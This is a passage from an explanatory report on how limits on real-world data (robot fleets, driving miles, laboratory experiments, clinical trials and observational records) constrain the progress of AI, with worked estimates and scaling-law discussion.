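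This test needs more real trials as the standard rises. To be 95 per cent confident that a robot fails less than once in 100 attempts, a developer needs about 300 real attempts without a failure. For the same confidence that it fails less than once in 10,000, the developer needs about 30,000.

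## Robots and vehicles: data gathered by acting in the world

A real robot produces at most one hour of experience per hour, however much computing power its owner has. If each attempt at a task takes two minutes, 30,000 attempts take one robot 1,000 hours. A simulator is much faster. According to *Physical AI*, NVIDIA simulated the equivalent of 6,500 hours of human demonstrations in 11 hours.

### What 1,000 robots can record in a year

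The number of usable hours that a fleet records in a year is

H = M × h × d × u

M is the number of machines, h the hours each one runs per day, d the number of working days and u the share of that time that produces usable recordings. A fleet of 1,000 robots running 16 hours every day can record at most 1,000 × 16 × 365 = 5.84 million hours a year. If repairs, failed recordings and putting objects back in place take up a third of the time, about 3.9 million usable hours remain.

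This is little data compared with what other AI models learn from. *Physical AI* cites an estimate by the roboticist Ken Goldberg that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train models that combine vision and language. The fleet's 3.9 million hours a year equal about 444 years of continuous recording, so it would need 225 years to gather 100,000 years of data. A fleet of 225,000 robots could gather that much in one year. This compares only the volume of data, and an hour of handling objects may teach a robot more than an hour of reading.

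The people who steer the robots may cost more than the robots themselves. A two-armed research system costs about $20,000, so 1,000 of them cost $20 million. Paying one person to steer each robot, at an assumed $20 an hour, would add $117 million a year.

More compute doesn't add machines or hours. It can raise u somewhat, for example if it is used to choose more informative tasks, and it can help one person supervise several robots. For a fixed fleet, the compute elasticity is therefore probably near the bottom of the initial guess of 0 to 0.2. Compute for language models has grown fivefold a year. If compute for robotics grows as fast, and the best dataset size grows with the square root of compute, a developer would need 2.2 times as many robots each year for data collection to keep pace.

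### How people record robot data

In remote operation, a person steers a robot while a computer records the camera images, the commands and what happens. These recordings are the most useful kind for that robot, but people produce them slowly. For the DROID dataset, 50 people at 13 institutions spent a year recording 76,000 movements in 564 scenes. The recordings average 17 seconds and total 350 hours, or seven hours per person. The imaginary fleet would record that much in about half an hour.

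*Maybe Data Really is All You Need* credits two inventions with making data collection much easier. With ALOHA, the operator moves a pair of small arms and the robot's arms copy them. A mobile kit with all four arms costs a little over $30,000, about as much as a single research arm used to cost. UMI is a hand-held gripper with a camera. It costs a few hundred dollars and needs no robot. Three people used it to record 1,400 demonstrations in 30 places with 12 person-hours of work. The recordings don't show how a robot's arm would have to move, so the arm may be unable to make some of the demonstrated movements.

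Video from a head-mounted camera is even cheaper to collect. *Physical AI* describes an experiment in which an hour of recording produced about 1,400 demonstrations, compared with 135 from an hour of remote operation. But human hands differ from grippers, and video doesn't record forces or motor commands. In *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) used software to estimate hand movements in 20,854 hours of such video, most of it from everyday settings such as homes, shops and factories.

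The largest collection comes from Generalist, a company that sells robot models. Its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reported 270,000 hours of data in November 2025, growing by more than 10,000 hours a week, and declared that robotics was "no longer limited by data". By April 2026 the company had half a million hours, about as much as that rate would produce. It recorded the training data for its base models with cheap devices worn by people, not with robots.

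| Collection | Method | Size |
|---|---|---|
| DROID | Remote operation | 76,000 recordings, 350 hours |
| AgiBot World | 100 robots | About 1 million recordings |
| Open X-Embodiment | Pooled data from 34 laboratories | Over 1 million recordings |
| Ego4D | First-person video | 3,670 hours |
| EgoScale | First-person video | 20,854 hours |
| Generalist | Worn devices | Over 500,000 hours |

Recordings of people's hands are media data, so their supply depends on how many people a company can pay. 250 people each recording for 40 hours a week would produce Generalist's 10,000 weekly hours. These recordings may also stay useful longer than remote-operation data. *Pathways to Data Scaling Law of Robotics Foundation Model* points out that remote-operation data become less useful whenever a company redesigns its robot.

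### Are robots short of data or of compute?

Epoch AI estimated that in August 2025 the largest models for robot manipulation (handling objects) typically trained with about 1 per cent of the compute of frontier models in other fields. That 1 per cent includes any earlier training on text and images. Among ten models that Epoch AI checked more closely, the most compute used for robot training itself was about 10^23 operations, a five-thousandth of the compute used for Grok 4.

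Many of the strongest robot models come from companies that also train much larger models of other kinds. Epoch AI therefore argues that these companies have enough compute but can't yet use it effectively on robots. This is plausible, but it doesn't show that data are the reason. Epoch AI based its conclusion about data on correspondence with robotics experts and public commentary, and it mentions hardware as another possible constraint. Companies might also prefer small models because robots have to react quickly, or spend little because robots don't yet earn much.

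The estimate is uncertain. Epoch AI left out many models, including Google's Gemini Robotics, because it couldn't estimate their compute well enough. It also didn't count the compute used to generate simulated data. The comparison is more than a year old, and robot datasets have grown a lot since.

Experiments that vary the amount of data or the model size give more direct evidence. When Zheng and colleagues trained models on 1,000 or 2,000 hours of video, the models soon began to overfit, so data was the limit and longer training would not have helped. Models trained on 10,000 hours or more kept improving throughout training. Generalist had far more data and found that model size was the limit, because models with 1 billion parameters stopped improving while those with 7 billion continued. Most academic groups have datasets closer to Zheng's smaller ones, so a shortage of data probably explains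 much of the gap that Epoch AI found.

### Scaling laws for robot learning

Several groups have measured how robot models improve with more data, and some of the largest studies come from companies with something to sell. NVIDIA, where most of Zheng's group work, sells chips and software for robots. The group fitted this law to the error in predicting human hand movements:

L = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln D

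The paper says that D is the number of hours, but the error would then be negative above about 3,000 hours, so D is probably in thousands of hours. Every doubling of the data lowers the error by about 0.002. The paper reports no evidence of diminishing returns, which is true for each doubling, but each additional hour lowers the error by less than the one before.

The group then adapted the models to five difficult tasks, such as unscrewing bottle caps and moving liquid with a syringe, using at most 100 robot demonstrations of each. The average completion score, which gives credit for partly finished tasks, rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of video to 0.71 with 20,000. The gap to a perfect score fell from 0.70 to 0.29. If this gap follows a power law, the exponent is about 0.29, and halving the gap again would take about 11 times as much video.

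Generalist reports a power law for prediction error:

L(D) = (D_c/D)^α

D is the number of recorded movements, and D_c and α are constants for each task. The announcement's text gives no value for α, so it is hard to check how much adding data would help. Prediction error is also an unreliable measure of skill. *Physical AI* cites a study in which the version of a model with the lowest error did significantly worse on the task than the version that performed it best. But Generalist also found that more data raised success rates on real robots.

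*Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025) also found a power law, using the AgiBot World data. *UniWAM* (2026) trained models on 250 to 5,000 hours of robot data, with or without an equal amount of first-person human video. The video made results worse at the smaller sizes, began to help at 1,000 hours, and helped more at larger sizes. This is some evidence against Sergey Levine's worry that better models will learn less from substitutes for robot data, although the experiment varied the amount of data and not the model.

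Where people record the data matters as well. *Physical AI* describes an experiment in which people recorded demonstrations with hand-held grippers. Success in new places rose roughly as a power law in the number of places and objects in the training data, while more demonstrations in the same place soon stopped helping. In one afternoon, four people collected enough varied data to train a robot that succeeded about 90 per cent of the time at two tasks in new places. A thousand robots in a thousand homes could therefore collect much more useful data than a thousand in one warehouse.

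Tasks that need great precision can require far more data. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) fitted this law to simulated tasks such as putting a peg in a hole:

log N = m/(P − c) + n

N is the number of demonstrations needed for a given success rate, P is the allowed error in position, c is the finest precision the system can reach, and m and n are fitted constants. Each time the gap between P and c halves, the first term doubles. If that term multiplies the number of demonstrations needed by 10 when P is 2 mm above c, it multiplies it by 100 at 1 mm and by 10,000 at 0.5 mm. A better camera can lower c, which may help more than any realistic number of demonstrations.

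Broad training can reduce how much data each new task needs. Generalist reports that its GEN-1 model averaged 99 per cent success on three tasks (servicing robot vacuums, folding boxes and packing phones) after about an hour of robot data for each. The company's previous model succeeded 64 per cent of the time, and a model without the broad training 19 per cent. According to Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, the next model succeeded 59 per cent of the time after a single demonstration and 83 per cent after training on five minutes of data. The company chose the tasks itself, and those for GEN-1.5 were short and simple. Still, an hour per task is little enough that a company could teach a robot many new jobs, once someone has paid for the half a million hours of data used in broad training.

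### Do working robots supply their own data?

Robots that do useful work could record their successes and failures, train on them and then do more work. The first large examples involved grasping, because a robot can detect on its own whether it is holding something. One early project used up to 14 robots to record more than 800,000 grasp attempts. For most other tasks, a person or another model has to judge the result.

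*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) tested this kind of loop on up to 96 robots made by AgiBot. People first trained the robots with demonstrations and corrections. After that, they only marked each attempt as a success or failure and put the objects back. When a robot failed, the training program took the last few seconds before the failure, looked for similar moments in successful attempts by any robot, and gave those moments more weight in training. In a test with 16 robots, the success rate for packing a phone and its accessories into a box was 86.7 per cent with this search and 64.2 per cent without it.

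Each robot collected data for the same length of time, so larger fleets had more data. Success at packing phones started at 79.2 per cent, fell below that after training with eight robots, and reached 98.3 per cent with 96. Each success rate comes from 120 attempts on two robots that had supplied no training data. Failures fell from 16 to 2 as the fleet grew from 16 robots to 96, but two failures are too few to fit a scaling law. On average, a robot in the fleet developed a fault every 22 minutes, but the fleet lost only 1.3 per cent of its time because the other robots kept working.

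Larger fleets also learn faster, though usually not in proportion to their size. In *SOP* (2026), a study published by AgiBot, one robot took about 174 minutes to reach 80 per cent success and four robots took 72, according to *Physical AI*. That is a speed-up of 2.4, although *SOP* describes its speed-up as near-linear. In *ENPIRE* (2026), learning a pushing task took about five hours with one robot and two with eight. The speed-up may be less than proportional partly because robots have to try out each improvement before the next can be made.

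*How Much Is Robot Deployment Data Worth?* argues that working robots are unlikely to supply much useful data. To be worth using, a robot usually has to succeed in at least 97 per cent of its attempts, and the easiest way to achieve this is to limit it to a narrow task. It then rarely fails, so it records few of the failures that would help it improve. The essay cites the Chinese company Xiaomi, which took about four months to raise a robot's success rate at inserting nuts from 90.2 to 98 per cent.

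A large fleet can partly make up for how rarely each robot fails. A robot that packs phones with 98.3 per cent success, taking two and a half minutes per attempt, fails about once every two and a half hours. At 99.9 per cent success, it fails about once every 42 hours, but 1,000 such robots running 16 hours a day would still record about 380 failures a day.

The narrow range of tasks is a bigger problem. All 380 failures would happen while robots were packing phones, and most would probably teach a robot little about cooking or repairing a pipe. *Learning from Fleet Experience* doesn't answer this objection, because its robots trained separately for each of five tasks. The essay describes homes as a better source of variety, and it suggests that companies elsewhere employ people to think up new tasks. It predicts that the growing number of robots will eventually solve the problem, provided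 their owners share the data.

It is hard to predict how quickly that could happen. *Teach and Grow* (2026) notes that most scaling laws describe training before a robot starts work, or extra computation during a single attempt. They don't directly describe a robot that keeps learning new skills on the job.

### Why driving has gone further

The deployment essay treats driving as an exception because this one task is valuable enough to justify collecting data almost indefinitely. Cars also record data during ordinary trips, and no one has to reset the road after each attempt.

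*Physical AI* describes a study that trained models on 500,000 hours of driving to predict traffic and plan a route through it. Prediction error fell as a power law in compute, and the models drove better in tests. The best model size (N) grew 1.5 times as fast as the dataset size (D). If N grows as D^1.5 and compute is proportional to N × D, compute grows as D^2.5, so the best dataset size grows as compute to the power 0.4. Driving data would need an elasticity of about 0.4 to keep up, slightly less than the 0.5 needed for text.

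Ordinary driving soon becomes repetitive, and what developers need most is recordings of rare situations. A fleet of 1,000 cars driving 16 hours a day at an average of 20 miles an hour covers 117 million miles a year. If a situation occurs at random, the chance that the fleet never meets it in that year is e^(−117/m), where m is the average number of miles between occurrences, in millions:

| Situation occurs once every | Expected number in a year | Chance of none |
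|---|---|---|
| 1 million miles | 117 | Almost 0 |
| 10 million miles | 12 | 0.001% |
| 100 million miles | 1.2 | 31% |
| 1 billion miles | 0.1 | 89% |

There may be a great many kinds of very rare driving situations. If 1,000 kinds each occur once every billion miles, the fleet meets one of them about every three days, and in the first year that kind is usually new to it. Driving therefore keeps producing new situations long after the cars handle the usual ones well, while a robot that packs phones may run out of new situations fairly soon.

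Total mileage can still be misleading. Cars that stay on city streets collect no data on how traffic merges on a freeway or how a construction crew closes one, however far they drive. Safety is also hard to measure when crashes are rare. If injury crashes happened once every million miles, the fleet would have about 117 a year, give or take 11, which is enough to detect a large improvement. But it would have only about one fatal crash a year if those happened once every 100 million miles, which is far too few to tell whether the cars are safer than people.

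According to the deployment essay, Tesla had recorded millions of miles of driving, but not enough to produce a fully self-driving taxi. The company instead put robotaxis on the road in cities such as Austin with people ready to step in, and could learn from the moments when they intervened. Compute can help find such moments in the recordings and create variations of them in a simulator, but the first example usually has to come from the road.

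## Laboratory experiments and clinical trials

The result of a robot's grasp is usually known within seconds. Cells may take days to respond to a drug, and a clinical trial may take years to show whether the drug helps patients. Computing power speeds up the planning and analysis of such tests, but it rarely shortens the tests themselves.

### The five steps of an experiment

In a typical experiment, researchers design the test, prepare the samples, wait for something to happen, measure the result and analyse the data. AI mainly shortens the design and the analysis, while robots shorten the preparation and the measurement. Buying more robots and instruments cuts queues and lets a laboratory run more tests at once, but cells still grow at the same speed.

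The table uses made-up times for a small test of a drug on cells. It assumes that AI makes design and analysis ten times as fast, and that robots make preparation and measurement four times as fast.

| Step | Days now | With AI | With AI and robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Preparation | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Waiting | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Measurement | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Analysis | 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
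| Total | 10 | 6.4 | 4.15 |

AI alone makes the whole cycle 1.6 times as fast, and AI with robots 2.4 times.

Researchers in biology, chemistry and materials science spend about 40 per cent of their time on physical work, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) uses an economic model to estimate that, if AI did all the non-physical work, scientific output on the same budget would be three to four times as high in these fields, compared with 15 to 16 times in fields such as computing and mathematics. With today's AI, the estimate for chemistry is only 1.41 times.

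These gains come from a model that doesn't fully count the cost of equipment and materials. They are also larger than those from the simple speed-up formula, which gives at most a 2.5-fold gain if 40 per cent of the work stays as slow as before.

A slow test can also be hard to interpret. Zitnik (2026) points out in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that biomedical tests, unlike checks in mathematics, are slow, costly and only partly informative. If a drug fails to kill cancer cells in a dish, the idea behind it may be wrong, but the dose may also have been too low or the cells unhealthy. Researchers then need another experiment to find out why the drug failed.

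### Cells, materials and patients

The costs in the first two rows are rough orders of magnitude for materials only, without equipment or wages.

| Experiment | Typical waiting | Cost | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell assay | 1 to 3 days after adding a drug | Cents to a few dollars per sample | Cell growth and response |
| Materials synthesis | Hours to days in a furnace | A few dollars to a few hundred per sample | Heating, cooling and chemical reactions |
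| Large drug trial | Several years | About $48 million | Recruiting patients and following their health |

A cell assay measures how cells respond to a treatment. It is easy to run in parallel because a plastic plate smaller than a paperback can hold 384 separate samples.

Materials synthesis can be quick too. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes A-Lab, a laboratory in California where robots try recipes and software chooses the next one. In 2023 it tried about 350 recipes in 17 days, or roughly 21 a day. Its developers reported making 41 of 58 target compounds, but other chemists disputed whether the analysis had identified them correctly and whether they were new.

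Drug trials are far slower. The industry group BIO analysed trials from 2011 to 2020 and found that successful drugs took 10.5 years on average from the first human trial to approval. Phase I, which mainly tests safety, took 2.3 years. Phase II, the first real test of whether the drug works, took 3.6 years, and the larger phase III trials took 3.3. Regulatory review took the remaining 1.3 years. Moore and colleagues estimated in 2020 that the trials supporting approval cost a median of $48 million each, or about $41,000 per patient.

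Money can shorten some trials by paying for more patients. Suppose a trial of a heart drug needs 500 heart attacks to show clearly whether the drug works, and 2 per cent of the patients have one each year. The trial needs 500/0.02 = 25,000 patient-years, which could mean 5,000 patients for five years or 25,000 for one year. At $41,000 each, the extra 20,000 patients would cost $820 million, although the shorter follow-up would save part of that. But if the drug takes three years to start working, the one-year trial will miss the benefit.

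Trials can be fast under good conditions. In 2020, Pfizer and BioNTech's Covid-19 vaccine went from the start of its main trial to emergency authorisation in the United States in less than five months. The trial had about 43,000 volunteers, and the virus was spreading so quickly that 170 of them soon fell ill. By contrast, Transformer gives the example of an AI that might have to wait 60 years to learn which medicines slow ageing.

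### How 50 years of experiments made AlphaFold possible

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is the best-known case of AI replacing slow experiments. A protein is a chain of amino acids whose folded shape largely determines what it does. Finding one shape in the laboratory could take months or years. Researchers often had to grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays at it and work out the positions of the atoms from how the rays scattered.

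In 1971 biologists founded the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that began with seven protein structures. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on about 170,000 structures. The archive's managers estimate that determining a structure costs about $100,000 on average, so repeating those experiments would cost around $17 billion. AlphaFold 2's main training run took only about 11 days on 128 cores in Google's AI chips.

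In a blind test in 2020, AlphaFold 2 predicted protein structures with a typical error of about the width of an atom. DeepMind later published predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, over a thousand times as many as the model had trained on.

DeepMind also used compute to add to the training data. It had an early version of the network predict structures for about 350,000 protein sequences, then trained the final network on the predictions that seemed reliable, along with the real structures. The method also used large databases of protein sequences, which contain clues about shape because amino acids that tend to change together in related species are often close together in the folded protein.

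AlphaFold may not have needed all the structures in the archive. OpenFold, an open copy of AlphaFold 2, reached nearly the same accuracy when trained on about 10,000 protein chains, which suggests that a good learning method can work with a much smaller archive. However, researchers spent decades finding that method, and they used the rest of the archive to test ideas along the way.

Protein structure was also a convenient problem, with data of a kind that few other areas of biology have. Most proteins in the archive have one main shape, two laboratories that measure it usually agree, and journals required researchers to deposit their results in a common format.

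Automation might build the next archive faster. DeepTech深科技's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026) reports that the US National Science Foundation gave Northwestern University $20 million for an automated laboratory intended to make and test more than 300,000 proteins in four years. That is about $67 per protein. The comparison with the Protein Data Bank is loose, because testing what a protein does is often much easier than finding its structure.

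### Predicting how cells respond

Biologists would like a similar model for cells that predicts what happens when someone adds a drug or switches off a gene. Such a "virtual cell" could replace many assays. The usual training data record how active each gene is in single cells after a treatment.

Tahoe Therapeutics released Tahoe-100M, a dataset on 100 million cells, in 2025. It covers about 1,100 treatments (379 drugs at several doses) in 50 cancer cell lines, which are populations of cells that laboratories can keep growing. The company grew many lines together and told the cells apart afterwards by their genetic differences, so it could test a drug on all those lines in one experiment.

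The dataset has a hundred million cells but only 55,000 combinations of 50 cell lines and 1,100 treatments, or about 1,800 cells per combination. The extra cells make each average more precise but don't show what a new drug would do. The dataset also records cells after only 24 hours, and cancer cells in a dish differ from healthy tissue in a body.

There are a huge number of possible experiments. People have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, so there are about 200 million ways to switch off two of them. Testing every pair once in each of Tahoe's 50 cell lines would cover 10 billion combinations, about 180,000 times as many as the dataset contains. A model therefore has to predict the results of most combinations from a tiny sample.

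So far the results are mixed. In 2025, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders compared seven deep-learning models with simple rules. Five were foundation models, which had first trained on large collections of cells. For pairs of genes, one rule added the two genes' separate effects. If switching off gene A raises the activity of a third gene by 2 units and switching off gene B lowers it by 1, the rule predicts that switching off both will raise it by 1. None of the seven models predicted the effects of pairs better than this rule. The models also did not consistently beat simple methods on genes missing from the training data.

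This test used fairly small sets of treated cells, and more data may help. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, trained its State model on more than 100 million treated cells, including Tahoe-100M, and reported that the model beat simple baselines on the largest datasets. Other researchers have argued that common accuracy measures give high scores to models that predict the average response, which makes good models look no better than simple baselines.

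AlphaFold's predictions were often good enough for biologists to use in place of a measurement, but researchers who predict cell responses still disagree about whether their models are more accurate than simple addition. More compute alone probably won't settle this, because the models mainly need measurements of more drugs, cell types and time points.

### What automated laboratories achieved in 2025 and 2026

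A self-driving laboratory combines robots with software that picks the next experiment from the results so far. One of the largest projects connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The aim was to make a protein more cheaply in a mixture of molecules taken from cells. According to R&D World, the system ran 36,000 experiments in six months and cut the cost to $422 per gram. This was 40 per cent below the previous best. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* also reports a 27 per cent higher concentration of the protein.

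OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) argues that iteration is the bottleneck in much of life science and that automated laboratories can remove it. The project supports part of this claim. Robots tested thousands of mixtures at once, far more than a person could have prepared by hand. But the 36,000 experiments came in six rounds averaging about a month each, so GPT-5 could learn from results only six times. People still prepared and loaded the chemicals and improved the laboratory procedures. All the optimisation used a single, easily measured protein.

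Smaller projects need fewer experiments. The AI system in *La Agente Óptima* (2026) raised the yield of a chemical reaction from 30 to 59 per cent in 23 experiments over five days. It used much less starting material than a campaign directed by people and cost less, even though running the AI was expensive.

In *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (2026), a robot mixed dyes to match a target colour. It ran six campaigns of 48 experiments each without human help, at about five minutes per experiment. A language model seemed to need fewer experiments than Bayesian optimisation, a standard statistical method for choosing the next test. These results are encouraging, but mixing dyes involves almost no waiting and the robot can measure success exactly.

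Feedback is less clear in biology. 科学网's *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (2026) describes a prototype Google laboratory that designs molecules, tests them with a robot and uses the results to plan the next round. In one search, the system appeared to have found a better molecule, but control experiments showed that it didn't recognise its target. The system then changed its design rules, and the next round went better. Without the controls, it would have learned from a false success. Researchers still review the designs, check the plans and watch the robot.

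A robot scientist at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden studies baker's yeast. It can find open questions, propose experiments and evaluate the results, according to Chalmers' *Från hypotes och experiment till nya upptäckter* (2026). This is closer to ordinary science than improving a recipe is, though yeast is among the easiest organisms to grow and the best studied.

Setting up a laboratory can take longer than running it. *LabApprentice* (2026) mentions a mobile-robot procedure that took more than a year to develop and debug. The paper's AI system is designed to shorten this work by writing the robot's programs and checking each step against readings from the laboratory's instruments. People also have to deal with breakdowns. Sisson (2026), in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, describes students who look after laboratories that run around the clock.

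People also choose the goal and the tools, and *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) considers expert judgement essential for deciding whether a result is scientifically meaningful. Most of the successes above improved one or two numbers, such as cost or yield. They are good evidence that AI can choose the next experiment well when the goal is clear, but weaker evidence about research where nobody yet knows what to measure.

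### A growing backlog of untested hypotheses

If AI speeds up thinking more than testing, untested ideas should accumulate. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. About 41 per cent had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, and about 25 per cent had a shrinking one. The scientists said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week.

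In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), about 44 per cent of respondents said that their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years. Nearly a quarter named physical experiments or data collection as their main constraint, as did almost a third of those in the physical sciences and engineering.

The gap between 41 and 25 per cent is too large to be due to chance, since sampling error for a survey of this size is about 4 percentage points. A bigger concern is that the participants came from online panels, so frequent AI users may be overrepresented, as Hall notes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

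The survey records what scientists notice about their own work, but it can't show that AI caused the backlog. It had no comparison group without AI, and a laboratory might also fall behind after losing staff or funding. Codreanu told Gamble that the study didn't examine the quality of the waiting hypotheses. A longer backlog matters little if most of them are poor.

Discovery can speed up even while the backlog of untested ideas grows. Suppose a laboratory can test 10 ideas a month and AI raises the number of new ideas from 12 a month to 50. The backlog then grows by 40 a month instead of 2. But if AI can also pick the 10 most promising ideas, the laboratory may make more discoveries than before with the same number of tests. A better measure of discovery would be how many hypotheses laboratories test each month and how many turn out to be right.

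Checking AI's work takes up some of the time it saves. Codreanu told Hall that 89 per cent of the scientists who save time spend more than a tenth of that time checking AI's output, and 46 per cent spend more than a quarter. Usage records suggest that much of AI's help is with desk work. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) found in *Science at the Frontier* that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's research messages to ChatGPT.

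### Can better hypotheses replace experiments?

Some evidence supports Amodei's suggestion that AI could get by with fewer experiments by choosing better ones. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes a search for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. Stanford researcher Gary Peltz picked two drugs and DeepMind's Co-Scientist picked three. In tests on human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, but two of Co-Scientist's did. With so few drugs, this could be luck. If two of the five drugs work and the five were split at random, both would be among Co-Scientist's three 30 per cent of the time.

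Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that Claude matches or outperforms leading experts at designing proteins that bind to chosen targets. This could make many early tests unnecessary. But a molecule that binds perfectly to its target can still fail to help patients, because the target may have little to do with the disease.

Clinical trials are a harder test of a hypothesis. In BIO's figures, 52 per cent of drugs passed phase I, 28.9 per cent of those passed phase II, 57.8 per cent of those passed phase III, and regulators approved 90.6 per cent of the rest. The chance of passing every stage is:

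0.52 × 0.289 × 0.578 × 0.906 ≈ 0.079

Companies started human trials of about 13 drugs for each one that reached patients. Drugs are most likely to fail in Phase II, most often because they don't work well enough.

Better hypotheses can improve these odds. Minikel and colleagues found in 2024 that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to succeed when human genetic evidence linked their target to the disease. Choosing targets with such evidence means fewer failed trials, but the evidence comes from data about people, which a model can't produce with more computation.

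The record of AI-discovered drugs is promising but short. Jayatunga and colleagues counted 24 that had finished phase I by the end of 2023, of which 21 succeeded. Of the 10 that had finished phase II, 4 succeeded. If these rates held and success rates in later stages stayed the same, about 18 per cent of drugs entering trials would reach patients, so companies would need 5 or 6 candidates for each approval instead of 13.

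The phase I result suggests that AI helps to find safer molecules, although companies may also have started with easier targets. The phase II result is much less informative because, with 4 successes out of 10, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 74 per cent, which includes the usual 28.9 per cent.

If companies tested only drugs that work, they would waste far less money, but each drug would still spend about nine years in trials unless regulators accepted less evidence. Choosing better drugs to test mainly reduces the number of trials that companies run in parallel.

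Surrogate measurements, which change early and predict the outcome patients care about, could shorten the wait for trial results. For HIV drugs, researchers can tell within months whether a treatment is working by measuring the amount of virus in the blood, so they don't have to wait to see who develops AIDS.

Other surrogates have misled doctors. In the 1980s, many doctors gave heart-attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting to prevent deaths. A large trial then found that patients on two of these drugs died more than twice as often as patients on a placebo.

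Cancer drugs provide a broader test, because US regulators can approve them early based on surrogates such as tumour shrinkage. Liu and colleagues examined 46 such approvals from 2013 to 2017. After more than five years, follow-up trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for only 20. Some of the other drugs may still help patients, but the early measurements could not fully replace the longer trials.

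AI might find better surrogates by combining many early measurements, such as blood tests and scans. But to learn which combination works, it would need data from patients whose final outcomes doctors know. For a new kind of drug, getting that data requires at least one long trial.

### What would settle how far experiments can shrink

Researchers could measure the benefit of better choices in an automated laboratory. They would give the same goals and robots to several AI models with different amounts of compute, and compare the models with human experts and standard statistical methods. They would count the experiments, rounds and hours of human help each needed. If a model with a thousand times the compute reached the same result with a quarter of the experiments, the compute elasticity would be ln 4/ln 1,000, or about 0.2, the top of the initially guessed range for experimental data.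 The goals should include slow biological questions as well as recipes, since AI may save far more experiments on one kind of goal than the other.

Laboratories could also publish how long each of the five steps takes, because the share of time spent waiting limits how much AI and robots can speed up a project.

The best test of a cell model would be to have it predict the effects of new drugs in new cell types before anyone measures those effects. Researchers should compare its predictions with those from simple rules, and agree in advance on how to measure accuracy.

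The question about drugs will take longest to answer. Researchers would need about 290 AI-discovered drugs, and as many comparable ones found by other means, to tell a phase II success rate of 40 per cent from one of 29 per cent with reasonable confidence. Only 10 AI-discovered drugs had finished phase II by the end of 2023, and each new one takes more than three years to complete it.

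## Observational data: records of events nobody controls

Researchers cannot produce hurricanes or recessions on demand, as they can laboratory experiments. Records of these events therefore grow only when observers build more or better instruments or when more events happen.

### When instruments can replace waiting

A galaxy like the Milky Way has very roughly two supernovae (exploding stars) a century. Someone watching only our galaxy would need about 500 years to see ten. A telescope watching 500 similar galaxies should see ten in a year, and the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile photographs millions of galaxies every few nights. But some measurements require a nearby explosion. When a supernova was seen in a neighbouring galaxy in 1987, detectors caught about two dozen neutrinos, which are particles, from the star's core. For decades afterwards they caught none from another supernova.

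Gene sequencing depends almost entirely on instruments, because the organisms already exist. Reading a human genome cost about $100 million in 2001 and now costs well under $1,000. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that databases of protein sequences double every four years, which is about 19 per cent growth a year.

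Health cohorts, groups of people whom researchers follow for decades, need both people and time. The Framingham Heart Study began in 1948 with 5,209 adults in Massachusetts, while UK Biobank enrolled about 500,000 people between 2006 and 2010. UK Biobank gathered about 5 million person-years of data in ten years, and a study of Framingham's original size would need 960 years to gather as much. The larger cohort makes rare diseases much easier to study. But researchers can't yet use UK Biobank to learn how habits at 40 affect health at 80, and enrolling more 40-year-olds wouldn't shorten the wait.

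Time is the main limit on data in economic history. The United States had only 12 recessions between 1948 and 2020. Historians can digitise older archives or add other countries, but the crises of 2008 and 2020 hit most rich countries at once, so their records of those crises are not separate examples.

### How AI learned to forecast the weather

Weather has the best records of any large natural system, and AI has made unusually good use of them. Most AI forecasting models are trained on ERA5, a reanalysis produced by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. A reanalysis reconstructs past weather by combining old measurements with a physics-based model, which fills in places without measurements.

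Training adjusts the AI model to take the state of the atmosphere at one moment and predict the state a few hours later, typically six. To forecast ten days ahead, the model runs 40 times in a row, using each prediction as the input for the next.

Many weather models have trained on data from 1979 to 2017. At six-hour intervals, that record contains about 57,000 snapshots, each covering a million points on the globe. But it contains only 39 winters and about ten El Niños, the warm spells in the tropical Pacific that shift weather around the world. A finer grid would add more numbers to each snapshot, but no more winters or El Niños.

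This seems to be enough for ordinary weather. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's GraphCast beat the European Centre's best single forecast on 90 per cent of 1,380 measures. Its successor GenCast, which produces a set of possible forecasts, beat the Centre's own set on 97.2 per cent of 1,320 measures. Physics-based forecasts had gained roughly one day of useful range per decade, so AI caught up very fast, using mostly old data.

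These models still depend on physics. The reanalysis relies on it, and most AI models need a physics-based system to turn today's measurements into a starting point. AI forecasts tend to predict a tropical cyclone's track better than its strength. For Hurricane Helene in 2024, three AI models predicted the track about as well as the main American physics-based model but underestimated the winds near the surface.

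### How many years it takes to see a rare event

If an event happens once in 50 years at any given place, the expected number of cases is

cases = L × Y/50

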